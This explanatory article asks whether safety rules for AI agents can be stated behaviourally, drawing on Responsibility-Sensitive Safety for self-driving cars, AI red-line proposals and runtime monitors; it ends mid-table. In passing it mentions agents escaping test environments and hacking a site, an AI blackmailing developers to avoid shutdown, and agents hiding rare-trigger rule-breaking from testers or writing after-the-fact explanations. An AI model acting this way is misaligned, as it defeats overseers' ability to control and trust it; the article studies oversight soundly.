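# Can behavioural safety rules for AI agents be stated independently of how the agent works?

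## What would it mean to state a safety rule without describing the agent?

A behavioural safety rule for an artificial intelligence (AI) system limits what the system does and leaves open how it works. For example, the same speed limit applies to a learner, a taxi driver and a self-driving car, and a roadside camera can check it without identifying the driver. Engineers have written behavioural rules for self-driving cars, programs that learn by trial and error, and more recently language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that operate other software. The alternative is to put requirements on the system's internal workings, meaning its code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network), or the beliefs, goals and reasoning that people attribute to it.

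Safety rules that don't describe an AI system's internals are appealing because the internals of modern systems are hard to interpret and developers often replace them. It is less clear how many safety requirements can be stated this way, because some that sound purely behavioural can only be checked by comparing several runs or judging the system's purposes.

### Agents, traces and rules

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Suppose a small firm connects a language model to its files, its email and its bank account, and leaves it to deal with customers and suppliers. This office agent reads an invoice, emails the manager, reads the reply and pays. The record of one such run, with observations and actions in order, is a trace:

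o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

Each *o* is something the agent observed and each *a* is something it did. The agent's policy specifies what the agent does next, or how likely it is to take each action, after every possible course of events. Most of these never happen, so even a long trace shows only a little of the policy.

A behavioural rule sorts traces into allowed and forbidden ones, and for most purposes one can treat the rule simply as the set *R* of allowed traces. A run keeps the rule if its trace belongs to *R*. The agent keeps the rule if that holds for every trace it could produce in the surroundings where the firm uses it:

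T(π, E) ⊆ R

where π is the policy, E the environment, and T(π, E) the collection of all traces that the two can produce together. The agent appears only on the left. The firm can write down *R* before it has chosen a model, and need not touch *R* when it changes supplier. Whether the formula is true is another matter, and depends on the agent and its surroundings both.

One way to test whether a requirement is behavioural is to imagine replacing the agent with something that would act identically in every situation, such as a clerk following a very long instruction book. If the replacement could change whether the requirement is met, the requirement concerns how the agent works internally.

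A rule that doesn't describe the agent's internal workings still depends on some technical details, because somebody has to decide which events go into the trace. If a firm logs only bank transfers, it cannot state a rule about approvals. If it also logs the notes a model writes to itself, those notes become observable text.

### Four requirements on an office agent

The firm's manager might ask for the following:

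1. No payment without prior approval.
2. What the agent tells customer A must not depend on customer B's file.
3. Do not deceive.
4. The agent's reasoning must be readable.

The payment rule is the easy case because one trace is enough to tell whether the agent followed it. If the manager approves an invoice for €2,400 and the agent then pays it, the trace is in *R*. If the agent pays on Monday and the manager approves on Tuesday, it is not. The rule still has to be worded carefully to settle whether the old approval covers a corrected invoice for €4,200, and whether one approval can cover two payments. The manager has to answer these questions, but they are about invoices and approvals, so no fact about the model would help.

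A single trace is no longer enough to check the confidentiality rule. Suppose customer A asks what discount she can have and the agent offers five per cent. The exchange doesn't show whether the figure came from the price list or from B's contract. To find out, we have to compare the run with another in which only B's file is different, and see whether the answer to A changes. Rules about a set of traces taken together are called hyperproperties, and no set *R* of individually allowed traces can express this one. It is still a behavioural rule, because the clerk with the instruction book would get the same verdict as the model.

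Deception seems to be a different kind of case. People deceive, in the ordinary sense, when they try to make someone believe what they themselves think is false, so the definition refers to both a belief and an aim. The manager could substitute a rule about something observable, such as "never tell a supplier that a payment has gone out unless the bank record shows it". That rule would prohibit honest mistakes as well as lies, and it would allow true statements that the agent chose in order to mislead. Whether a better substitute exists is a separate dispute.

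The demand for readable reasoning is explicitly about how the agent works. A rule that every payment must come with a written explanation would be behavioural, but the manager also wants the explanation to be the reasoning that led to the payment. Two agents could make the same payments and write the same explanations, even though one reached its decisions through the written steps and the other decided first and then wrote explanations to fit.

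### Conduct, outcomes and two senses of "safety"

A safety rule that leaves out the agent's inner workings can concern either conduct or outcomes. "No deletion without approval" limits the agent's own acts, while "Nobody is harmed" limits what happens in the world, however it comes about. An agent can follow one kind of rule and break the other. The office agent may follow the payment rule by paying an approved invoice, yet lose the firm's money because the invoice was forged. It may also delete a duplicate file without asking, which breaks the deletion rule but hurts no one.

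An outcome rule is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to apply. Harm may appear months after the run has ended, and other people's acts may have contributed to it. Preventing the harm also requires an environment model, a description of how the world can respond to each action. A conduct rule about deletion needs little more than definitions of "delete" and "approve". But it relies on someone's guess about which acts lead to harm, and it protects people only as far as that guess is right.

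Computer scientists also use "safety" in a narrower sense. A safety property is a rule whose every violation occurs at a definite point in a single trace. The payment rule is a safety property because it is broken at the moment the money leaves. "No email on Sundays" is also one, although it has nothing to do with safety in the everyday sense. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, for instance that the agent answer every customer. No finite trace can show that the agent has broken this rule, because the answer may still come however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline of two working days would turn the rule into a safety property.

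An agent that does nothing makes no unapproved payments, deletes no files and leaks no contracts. A useless agent can therefore comply with prohibitions on acts, so a firm that wants its invoices paid has to ask for that separately.

### Stating, checking and enforcing

People who disagree about whether a rule "needs" the inside of an agent are often talking about different jobs. Stating a rule means fixing what it allows. Checking means finding out whether a past run kept it, or whether the agent will keep it in every run to come. Enforcing means preventing or stopping violations. (Lawyers also speak of enforcement when a regulator fines someone afterwards, which prevents a violation only by way of deterrence.)

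A manager can state the payment rule without knowing anything about the model, and an auditor can check last month's runs using the bank statement and the approvals. Checking that the agent will never break the rule is far harder. A tester with black-box access, who can give the agent inputs and watch what it does but cannot look inside, sees only a sample of the policy. An agent that skips approval only when an invoice contains some rare phrase would probably pass. White-box access, meaning full knowledge of the code and weights, in principle lets a tester examine the whole policy, although having the weights of a large neural network is far from understanding them. Gray-box access is in between. For example, the tester may know which tools the agent has and what instructions it received.

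Enforcing the payment rule is again easy, because the firm can have the bank connection refuse any transfer that lacks a matching approval. This works for any model, including one that nobody could have certified. It secures the behaviour of the model and the bank connection together, but the model itself may keep attempting forbidden payments.

The other requirements differ in whether the firm can meet them without knowing how the agent works. A filter that reads only the conversation with customer A cannot recognise a figure taken from B's contract, but the firm can withhold B's file whenever the agent is serving A. This requires control over what the agent reads, but no knowledge of the weights. Readable reasoning has no similar workaround, because whether the text matches the agent's process depends on what that process is.

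### Behavioural red lines

People outside the laboratories have three practical reasons to want rules that don't mention an agent's internals. Such rules still apply when the model changes, outsiders such as auditors and courts can apply them without access to trade secrets, and they treat all makers alike, whatever their designs. These advantages matter most to governments, and the best-known public proposals come from the debate on international "red lines", prohibitions meant to hold in all circumstances.

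In March 2025, nine members of a council on the future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out this idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They distinguish unacceptable uses, which are things people must not do with AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which are things an AI system must not do even if they would make a user's legitimate request easier to fulfil, such as spying through webcams. In their view, a good red line prohibits something well defined, measurable, and severely and obviously wrong, and it applies the same way across places and times. Their nine examples include bans on self-replication, breaking into computer systems, impersonating a human and discriminatory actions, but they stress that they are not recommending any of them for regulation.

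Most of the nine lines avoid describing the agent's internals, with some success. The line on discrimination applies "whether intentional or inadvertent", so nobody has to establish a motive. The line on computer break-ins still applies a generation of models later. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models. A reader of the 2025 article could classify that as a violation without knowing how OpenAI had built the agents.

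However, the examples mix conduct with outcomes, and the ones about outcomes are the problem. Damage to a person's reputation is an outcome, and defamation law differs between countries. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because, as the World Economic Forum article concedes, what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge, which are facts about the user's mind rather than the agent's.

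Some proposals called behavioural red lines limit abilities instead. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, includes among its possible red lines a ban on systems *capable* of replicating themselves without human authorization. A system that could copy itself but never has would satisfy the 2025 wording and violate this one. An ability depends on the system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations it has not faced. Testers may be able to elicit the ability without examining the system's internals, but no record of ordinary good conduct proves that it is absent.

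*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website that gives only its authors' own views, shows the widest gap between stating a rule and checking it. The essay treats "autonomous self-replication" as open to a clear technical definition, because it involves identifiable acts, and "power-seeking" as much less so, since an agent may acquire computing power for a harmless task. It tentatively suggests forbidding actions that leave the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. This removes the motive from the definition but makes it depend on ability again. The essay says developers probably cannot show that a system built on a language model will never cross a well-defined line, because the models are opaque and a successful analysis would probably find violations, since a model that imitates people also picks up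 undesirable behaviour. Low error rates in testing would not be enough either, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that cause failures.

The authors argue that the rule need not wait, because nuclear regulators set the required failure rate before an operator knows how to reach it. This does show that a rule can be worth stating before anyone can check it. But the pessimism about proof applies to the model taken alone. Where a forbidden act has to pass through some point that others control, as payments pass through the bank, it may be possible to enforce the rule without proving that the model will follow it. Bad advice in a chat window passes through no such point, except perhaps a filter that has to understand the advice.

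Advocates of red lines are wary of relying on filters. The 2025 article calls for lines that take much more than simple output filters to observe, and the essay on the OECD's site calls for the system itself to be constrained by design. A barrier around the model that stopped every violation would satisfy the rule as worded, so insisting that the restraint lie within the model adds a requirement about how the agent works. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, leaves the means more open. It puts the burden of proof on developers and would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

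### Where the proposals stand

The Global Call, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December of that year. Existing law restricts uses of AI more than it restricts AI behaviours. For example, the European Union's AI Act restricts the people who deploy a system by banning public social scoring.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on states to agree on them. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, or one that blackmails developers to avoid being turned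 off. The escape is an observable event. The blackmail example includes a purpose, avoiding shutdown, though an explicit threat would leave little doubt about it.

The nearest thing to an agreement is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of nine states and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, better incident reporting, and mechanisms for developers to shut down their models. These provisions concern checking and enforcement, and the declaration does not list forbidden behaviours. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

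American opposition is a large part of the difficulty. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue on AI drift toward global governance, although the Center on International Cooperation also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November Guterres was still asking states for common baselines for the most advanced systems. He wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews. The next Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

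## How does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety define safe driving, and what does it assume about the car?

Self-driving cars have a behavioural rule exact enough to calculate with, which the red-line proposals lack. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out this rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS defines how much room a car must keep from other road users and how it must react when that room runs short. They call the definition "agnostic to the manner in which it is implemented", so it should apply equally to a neural network, a hand-written program and a human driver. Yet their central formula includes the car's own response time and braking ability.

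### Why RSS does not simply forbid accidents

A rule against ever being in a collision would be the natural place to start, but no car on a public road can keep it. Imagine a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If its neighbours close in, nothing it does will help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe when no accident can follow it, and here no such action exists. A rule against getting into this position would keep the car in the car park, because every wide motorway leads to it. (They also reject the idea of proving safety by miles driven, since the mileage would be impractically large.)

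Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. Human drivers can't prepare for everything that other people might do, so they make assumptions about the worst that others will reasonably do and drive accordingly. RSS puts numbers on those assumptions. It replaces an outcome rule, "no collisions", with a conduct rule that prevents collisions as long as everyone else stays within the assumptions.

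Some readings of "reasonable care" are too cautious. If a car could change lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed, it would never get across in dense traffic and would hold everyone up. Engineers also have to be able to check the rule. A manoeuvre that looks safe might make a crash unavoidable many seconds later, and engineers could not practically verify a rule that required them to trace every such chain of events.

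RSS starts from five rules of common sense:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way; others have to give it to you.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Under the third rule, a driver with a green light has priority but must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. Under the fifth, when somebody else's bad driving creates a danger, a car must brake or swerve to avoid it if it can do so while keeping to its duties towards everyone else.

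### The safe distance

The mathematics is easiest to follow for the first rule, with two cars going the same way in a single lane. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that moment. The gap between the cars must be large enough to prevent a collision.

Let *v* be the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The other quantities are the parameters of the model:

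- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most it can accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards;
- *B* is the most the front car will brake.

During the response time the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v + aρ. Braking from there, it needs a further (v + aρ)²/2b to stop. The front car stops after u²/2B. The safe distance is what the rear car needs minus what the front car covers:

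d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, d is zero.

This compares only where the cars stop, so we also have to rule out a collision before then. RSS assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*, meaning that the front car may brake harder than the rear car is required to. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower until both have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore narrowest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

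Take two cars at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. Let the response time be 1 s, the acceleration limit 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 26 m and reaches 27 m/s. It needs another 91 m to stop. The front car stops in 39 m, so the safe distance is 26 + 91 − 39, or about 78 m. Changing one parameter at a time gives the following:

| Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Safe distance |
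|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 108 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 117 m |

The two-second rule gives 50 m at this speed. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes a sample response time of 0.3 s with the same three accelerations as our first row. Those values also give about 50 m.

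The last row assumes that every car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this extreme case to explain a trade-off. The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. A high value of *B* makes it less likely that the front car will brake harder than assumed, but the gaps become too long for traffic to flow. A low value shortens the gaps but makes harder braking than assumed more likely. They want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

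### Why a car that responds properly does not hit the car in front

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The rear car must then make a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder for as long as the situation remains dangerous. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped.

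The proof that this prevents a collision uses induction. It divides the journey at moments when the gap is safe and shows that the car gets from each of these moments to the next without a crash.

The first such moment is when the rear car sets off, since a proper response forbids setting off in a dangerous situation. Suppose the gap is safe at some later moment. If it stays safe from then on, there is no collision, because the cars would have to come closer than the safe distance before they could touch. Otherwise, at some point the gap first falls to the safe distance, and the rear car begins its proper response. Because it starts at the safe distance and behaves no worse than the formula assumes, it can't reach the front car before either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops. If it stops, it may not move until the gap is safe. Both cases therefore lead to another safe moment,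 and the argument repeats for the rest of the journey.

It rests on two assumptions about the front car, which must never brake harder than *B* and never roll backwards. (RSS has a separate formula for cars moving towards each other.)

Under RSS, a car works out the proper response to each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest limit. This only works because the responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another. When cars move between lanes, RSS treats two cars as being in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response addresses whichever distance became unsafe last. Two cars side by side are always too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, the proper response is to stop the sideways movement. RSS comes with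 a proof that no collisions occur if all road users respond properly.

Other researchers have since checked parts of this by machine. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems in which software controls continuous motion. They proved that the safe distances work for two cars going the same way and for two cars heading towards each other in one lane. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that with any shorter gap, the worst-case behaviour ends in a crash. They left sideways movement to future work, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first, and their model of motion leaves out tyre friction.

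Because the gap is minimal, no other formula can safely shorten it under the same assumptions. Shortening it requires better information, such as evidence that the car responds faster or has stronger brakes than assumed, or that the car ahead can't brake as hard.

The formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) noticed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the cars might then collide partway through braking, even if the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. In our example, if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 3 m on the front car during the response time and another 4.5 m before their speeds are equal, so it needs 7.5 m. Koopman and colleagues supply an extra formula for such cases. This failure doesn't contradict the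 machine-checked proof, which assumes, as the original did, that *b* is smaller than *B*. It matters in practice because automated cars may well brake better than older vehicles in front of them.

### What the proof leaves informal

Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a condition that can be checked immediately (is the gap at least *d*?) paired with a response. Starting the response while the condition holds must not lead to a collision, and the response must respect the five common-sense rules. A theorem establishes the first requirement. For the second, Hasuo offers only what he calls an informal argument, because the five rules "are not formally defined conditions" and the mathematics does not define "recklessly".

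The proof therefore can't show that RSS captures the duty of care. A judge could accept the whole proof and still think that 78 m was too close behind a lorry with a loose load. This limitation matters because RSS is also meant to assign blame, by holding whoever failed to respond properly responsible for the accident. Hasuo thinks such a clear rule would be valuable to manufacturers, who currently can't tell how far their liability extends. But RSS is only one interpretation of the law, and it protects manufacturers only if courts or legislators adopt it.

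Coverage is also a problem, because engineers have to formulate and prove each rule for a particular kind of scene, such as following, cutting in or crossing. Hasuo expects a comprehensive set to take enormous effort. He also points out that some physically possible events fall outside every scene. For example, if a comet instantly stopped the car in front, the proof would fail, though nobody would blame the car behind.

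### Is the rule really independent of the car?

RSS passes the replacement test from the previous section. If we swap a car's driving software for something that acts identically, the verdict stays the same, because RSS refers only to positions, speeds and accelerations. To that extent Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right to call the definition agnostic. (They also call RSS "white-box", but that describes the safety model, every step of which is open to inspection, and has nothing to do with access to the car's software.)

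The parameters ρ, *a* and *b* describe the car that has to follow the rule. A regulator could set the same values for every car, as with a speed limit, but a car with poor brakes would then be unable to follow the rule in an emergency. Each type of car could instead have its own values, which the 2017 paper allows because a computer usually responds faster than a person and may brake more effectively. But then the set of allowed traces depends on the car. In our example, following at 60 m and 25 m/s is acceptable for a car that responds in half a second and forbidden for one that takes a second. Replacing the computer or the brakes might therefore require changing the rule.

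These are still modest facts about the car, since they don't concern its goals or how it reasons. If "the agent" means only the driving software, the brakes are part of its environment, and *b* belongs in the environment model. An inspector can measure braking on a test track without examining the software.

Response time is harder to treat in this way. The value of ρ must be at least as long as the slowest response the car will ever make, including one in fog, with an overloaded processor, to an object unlike anything in its training data. A day on a test track shows how quickly the car usually responds, but to establish the worst case, an engineer has to know something about how the software runs or add a simpler component whose timing is known.

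Hasuo favours a simplex architecture, in which a complex controller does most of the driving and may contain any amount of machine learning. A second, simple controller can carry out the proper response, and a decision module switches to it when an RSS condition is about to fail. The car's safety then depends only on the simple controller and the decision module. This design resembles the shields that researchers put around learning programs, which a later section covers.

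Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, worked out the handover of control for a car that has to pull over and stop at a marked spot. They used Event-B, a method in which engineers start from an abstract model, add detail step by step and prove each step consistent with the one before. They assumed nothing about the complex controller beyond basic limits on the car's motion. While trying to complete the proof, they found that the decision module must take over as soon as two control cycles of full acceleration could leave the car unable to stop comfortably before the spot.

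Engineers don't have to understand the complex controller as long as they fully understand the simple one and the timing of the switch between them. RSS is independent of how the hardest-to-analyse software works because it relies on a part of the car that engineers understand thoroughly.

### What the car can see

Drivers often excuse an accident by saying they couldn't see the other person, and the fourth RSS rule is an attempt to define how careful they should have been. An object's exposure time is the first moment at which nothing blocks the line between it and the car. From then on, the ordinary duties apply. Before then, the car must allow for a road user in any hidden place, moving at any speed, with some exceptions.

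RSS lets the car disregard hidden vehicles that are moving at unreasonable speeds. Otherwise it could never pull out from behind a building, because a hidden vehicle might always be approaching fast enough to make this dangerous. What counts as unreasonable depends on the place and on who has priority. The car may also disregard situations that could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules.

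The second exception matters on motorways. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s, and the leading car hides a stationary vehicle ahead, then swerves at the last moment. With braking of 10 m/s² the follower would need 45 m to stop, and drivers commonly leave much less. RSS lets the follower assume that the leading car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that is false and the follower hits the stationary vehicle, no one is clearly to blame, because the follower made a permitted assumption and the car that failed to keep a safe distance was not in the collision. RSS similarly lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car, such as a child, won't suddenly step out. Many people would call that assumption careless on a street beside a school, unless the regulator had set stricter values there.

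This rule depends on the car's equipment more directly than the rule about following distance does, because the line of sight begins at a sensor. A camera on the roof may see over a hedge that blocks the view of one in the bumper, so two cars at the same spot can have different duties. An outsider could still work out those duties from the positions of the sensors.

The rule is harder to apply when the software fails to recognise a cyclist in full view of the camera. The cyclist is visible under the definition of exposure time, so the car breaks the rule if it doesn't give a proper response. However, RSS states the duty in terms of road users that the car "observes". If that meant "detects", a car with worse perception would have fewer duties, which would be undesirable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by treating missed objects separately, as sensing errors. The proof about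 driving then assumes that the car's measurements of position and speed are accurate enough.

Their target is at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Such a mistake can be a miss, where the system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, or a ghost, where it sees danger that isn't there and may brake hard in front of a following car. Testing for this rate directly would mean recording about 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose instead to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies and let the majority decide. If each subsystem has a probability of at most *p* of either kind of mistake, then

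probability of a mistake by the whole system ≤ 6cp²

where *c* expresses how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by coincidence. If their failures are independent, *c* is 1. With *p* at one in 100,000, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, so the authors conclude that data on the order of 100,000 hours would be enough to test each subsystem.

To meet the target, *c* has to be below about 1.7. If bad weather made two subsystems fail together ten times as often as they would by chance, the bound would be six times the target. Joint failures are so rare that measuring *c* directly would require the amount of driving the scheme was designed to avoid. The paper instead argues from the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers,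 but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there.

That argument is reasonable, though data on joint failures would make it more convincing. It also depends on how the sensors work, so a tester with black-box access could not make it. The case for believing that a car will follow the driving rule therefore depends on how the car works, even if the rule itself may not.

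### Ice, hills and worn brakes

Koopman and colleagues accept the derivation of the safe distance but question whether anyone can know the numbers that go into it. Intel, the parent company of RSS's developer, Mobileye, funded the research and employed Weast, one of the co-authors.

A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip, and the grip depends on the road surface, the tyres and the force pressing them on to the road. On a downhill slope that force is smaller, and gravity also pulls the car forward. In a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or after the car drives through a puddle. So *b* is a prediction about braking over the next few seconds on a particular strip of road. It may differ even between two cars on the same stretch, for example if the leading car brakes on a track cleared of snow while the car behind, slightly to one side,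 is on ice.

It is no easier to determine how quickly the front car could stop. Most cars can't brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some owners fit better brakes and tyres, and a boulder falling on to the road could stop a car faster than any brakes. There is also always some chance that a sensor will produce a run of very wrong readings, and a car that is about to brake has little time to collect more.

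Assuming the worst road conditions would not give a car a workable safe distance. Koopman and colleagues imagine two cars crossing a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides across the ice and up the far side. The rear car starts down the dry upper slope, hits the ice halfway down and slides to the bottom, where the front car slides back into it. Even a large gap between them would have been too small. Koopman and colleagues also calculate safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. The distance is about 40 m when both cars brake well, but 727 m when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A single distance for all conditions would have to be at least that long, and other drivers would not accept it on a warm summer day.

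The 2017 paper already gave part of the answer. It states that the parameters can differ on wet roads, ice and snow, and that if the front car brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer holds and there may be an accident. So Koopman and colleagues show how much safety depends on the theorem's assumptions, but they have not found a mistake in the theorem itself.

Their own remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small classes, which they call micro-operational design domains, each with its own limits on braking, slope and so on. One can prove that RSS holds within each class, but not be certain that the car has chosen the right class. For example, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather would switch to the class for ice before detecting any. The same method handles hidden children better than a fixed assumption does. Traffic would stop if cars had to assume that every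 parked vehicle hid a child about to run out, but a ball rolling into the street is a good reason to slow to a crawl.

They anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere, and reply that the new form is easier to work with. That seems right, within limits. On a dry road, the car can keep a gap of 40 m and have a proof that it is enough, but the proof no longer holds once the car misjudges a patch of ice. The remedy also requires the car to monitor its own condition, and they suggest that it might apply its brakes now and then to check them. According to Hasuo, later researchers, including Weast, have tried to make RSS tolerate errors of perception.

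### What regulators ask of the car and its maker

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped that regulators would settle the parameters early. Some of that work moved to standards bodies. In 2022 Hasuo singled out the efforts towards IEEE 2846, an engineering standard on the assumptions about other road users used in safety models for automated vehicles.

The new international regulations rely less on numbers. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Bennett Jones' law-firm guide, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, identifies the two texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries have to put the first into effect through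 their own law. The second enters into force for every party to the underlying treaty that has not objected or opted out, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the markets that have endorsed the technical regulation.

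The draft's main requirement on driving is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as a central principle. It is a behavioural standard, but it brings back the vagueness of the duty of care that RSS was designed to remove, and the regulators have not supplied a formula to resolve it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's guide, contrasts the draft's "safety assurance" approach with reliance on explicit performance metrics. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group likewise said the texts depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management,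 its safety case and monitoring in service. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. On this description, a manufacturer could use RSS in its safety case, but keeping the RSS distance would not be enough for approval.

The UN rules therefore pair a requirement on driving with audits of the developer. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). They must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The audits cover the company's conduct and put no direct requirement on the car's software, although auditors may learn a good deal about the software.

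Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the approach technology-neutral and performance-based, but one provision does concern the software. Bennett Jones reports that vehicles may not rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. By the replacement test, this is a requirement on the inside of the car, because if two cars drove identically in every situation and only one rewrote its own software on the road, that one would be illegal. A likely reason for the ban is that test results and safety cases describe the system as it was when the manufacturer assembled them, so they soon become inaccurate if the system keeps changing.

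Gardner expects the UN regulation to help make it easier to introduce automated vehicles in Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already sets a similar standard, that of careful and competent human drivers, and makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The United States is taking a less strict approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 about updating its voluntary guidance, which could include a chapter on safety management systems.

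The UN texts are still developing. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that would require a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and harmonise the audit provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One faulty software update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars overnight, and the RSS formula cannot represent this risk because it compares two cars at a time.

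## Which rules can be enforced by watching actions alone?

RSS covers one kind of machine, and engineers have to prove it scene by scene. Computer-security researchers have asked more generally which rules a separate program could enforce on any software, just by watching what the software does and stepping in. Such a program is called a runtime monitor. For the office agent, it would sit between the language model and the firm's tools and either pass on or block each request before it takes effect.

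The classic answer comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which considers monitors whose only power is to terminate the program they are watching (the target) when it is about to break the rule. Firewalls and much of the access control in operating systems work this way. The monitor has a record of the target's steps so far and its next step, but no information about what the target will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

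### Three conditions

Schneider begins with a very broad definition, under which a rule may accept or reject the whole collection of runs that a target can produce. He then shows that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run singly. There is a set *R* of allowed traces, and the target keeps the rule exactly when all its traces belong to *R*.
2. Nothing can redeem a forbidden beginning. If a finite trace *t* is outside *R*, so is every longer trace that begins with *t*.
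3. Every violation appears after finitely many steps. If a trace is outside *R*, some finite beginning of it is already outside *R*.

Each condition reflects a limit on the monitor. The monitor watches only one run, so it has nothing to compare that run with. The target might halt at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a forbidden trace just because a later step might correct it. And the monitor can only intervene at some particular step.

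Together the conditions describe a safety property, because they give every violation a definite point in a single trace.

"Answer every customer" fails the test whether we classify runs with an unanswered email as forbidden or allowed. If we call them forbidden, the agent can still comply with the rule by answering later. If we call them allowed, an endless run in which the agent never answers breaks the rule, but every finite part of that run is allowed, so the monitor never reaches a step it should block.

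### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes enforceable rules with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of the steps that the target may take from each one. The monitor keeps track of the current state and terminates the target if it attempts a step that is not on the list. His simplest example forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file:

| Current state | Target reads a file | Target sends a message | Target does anything else |
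|---|---|---|---|
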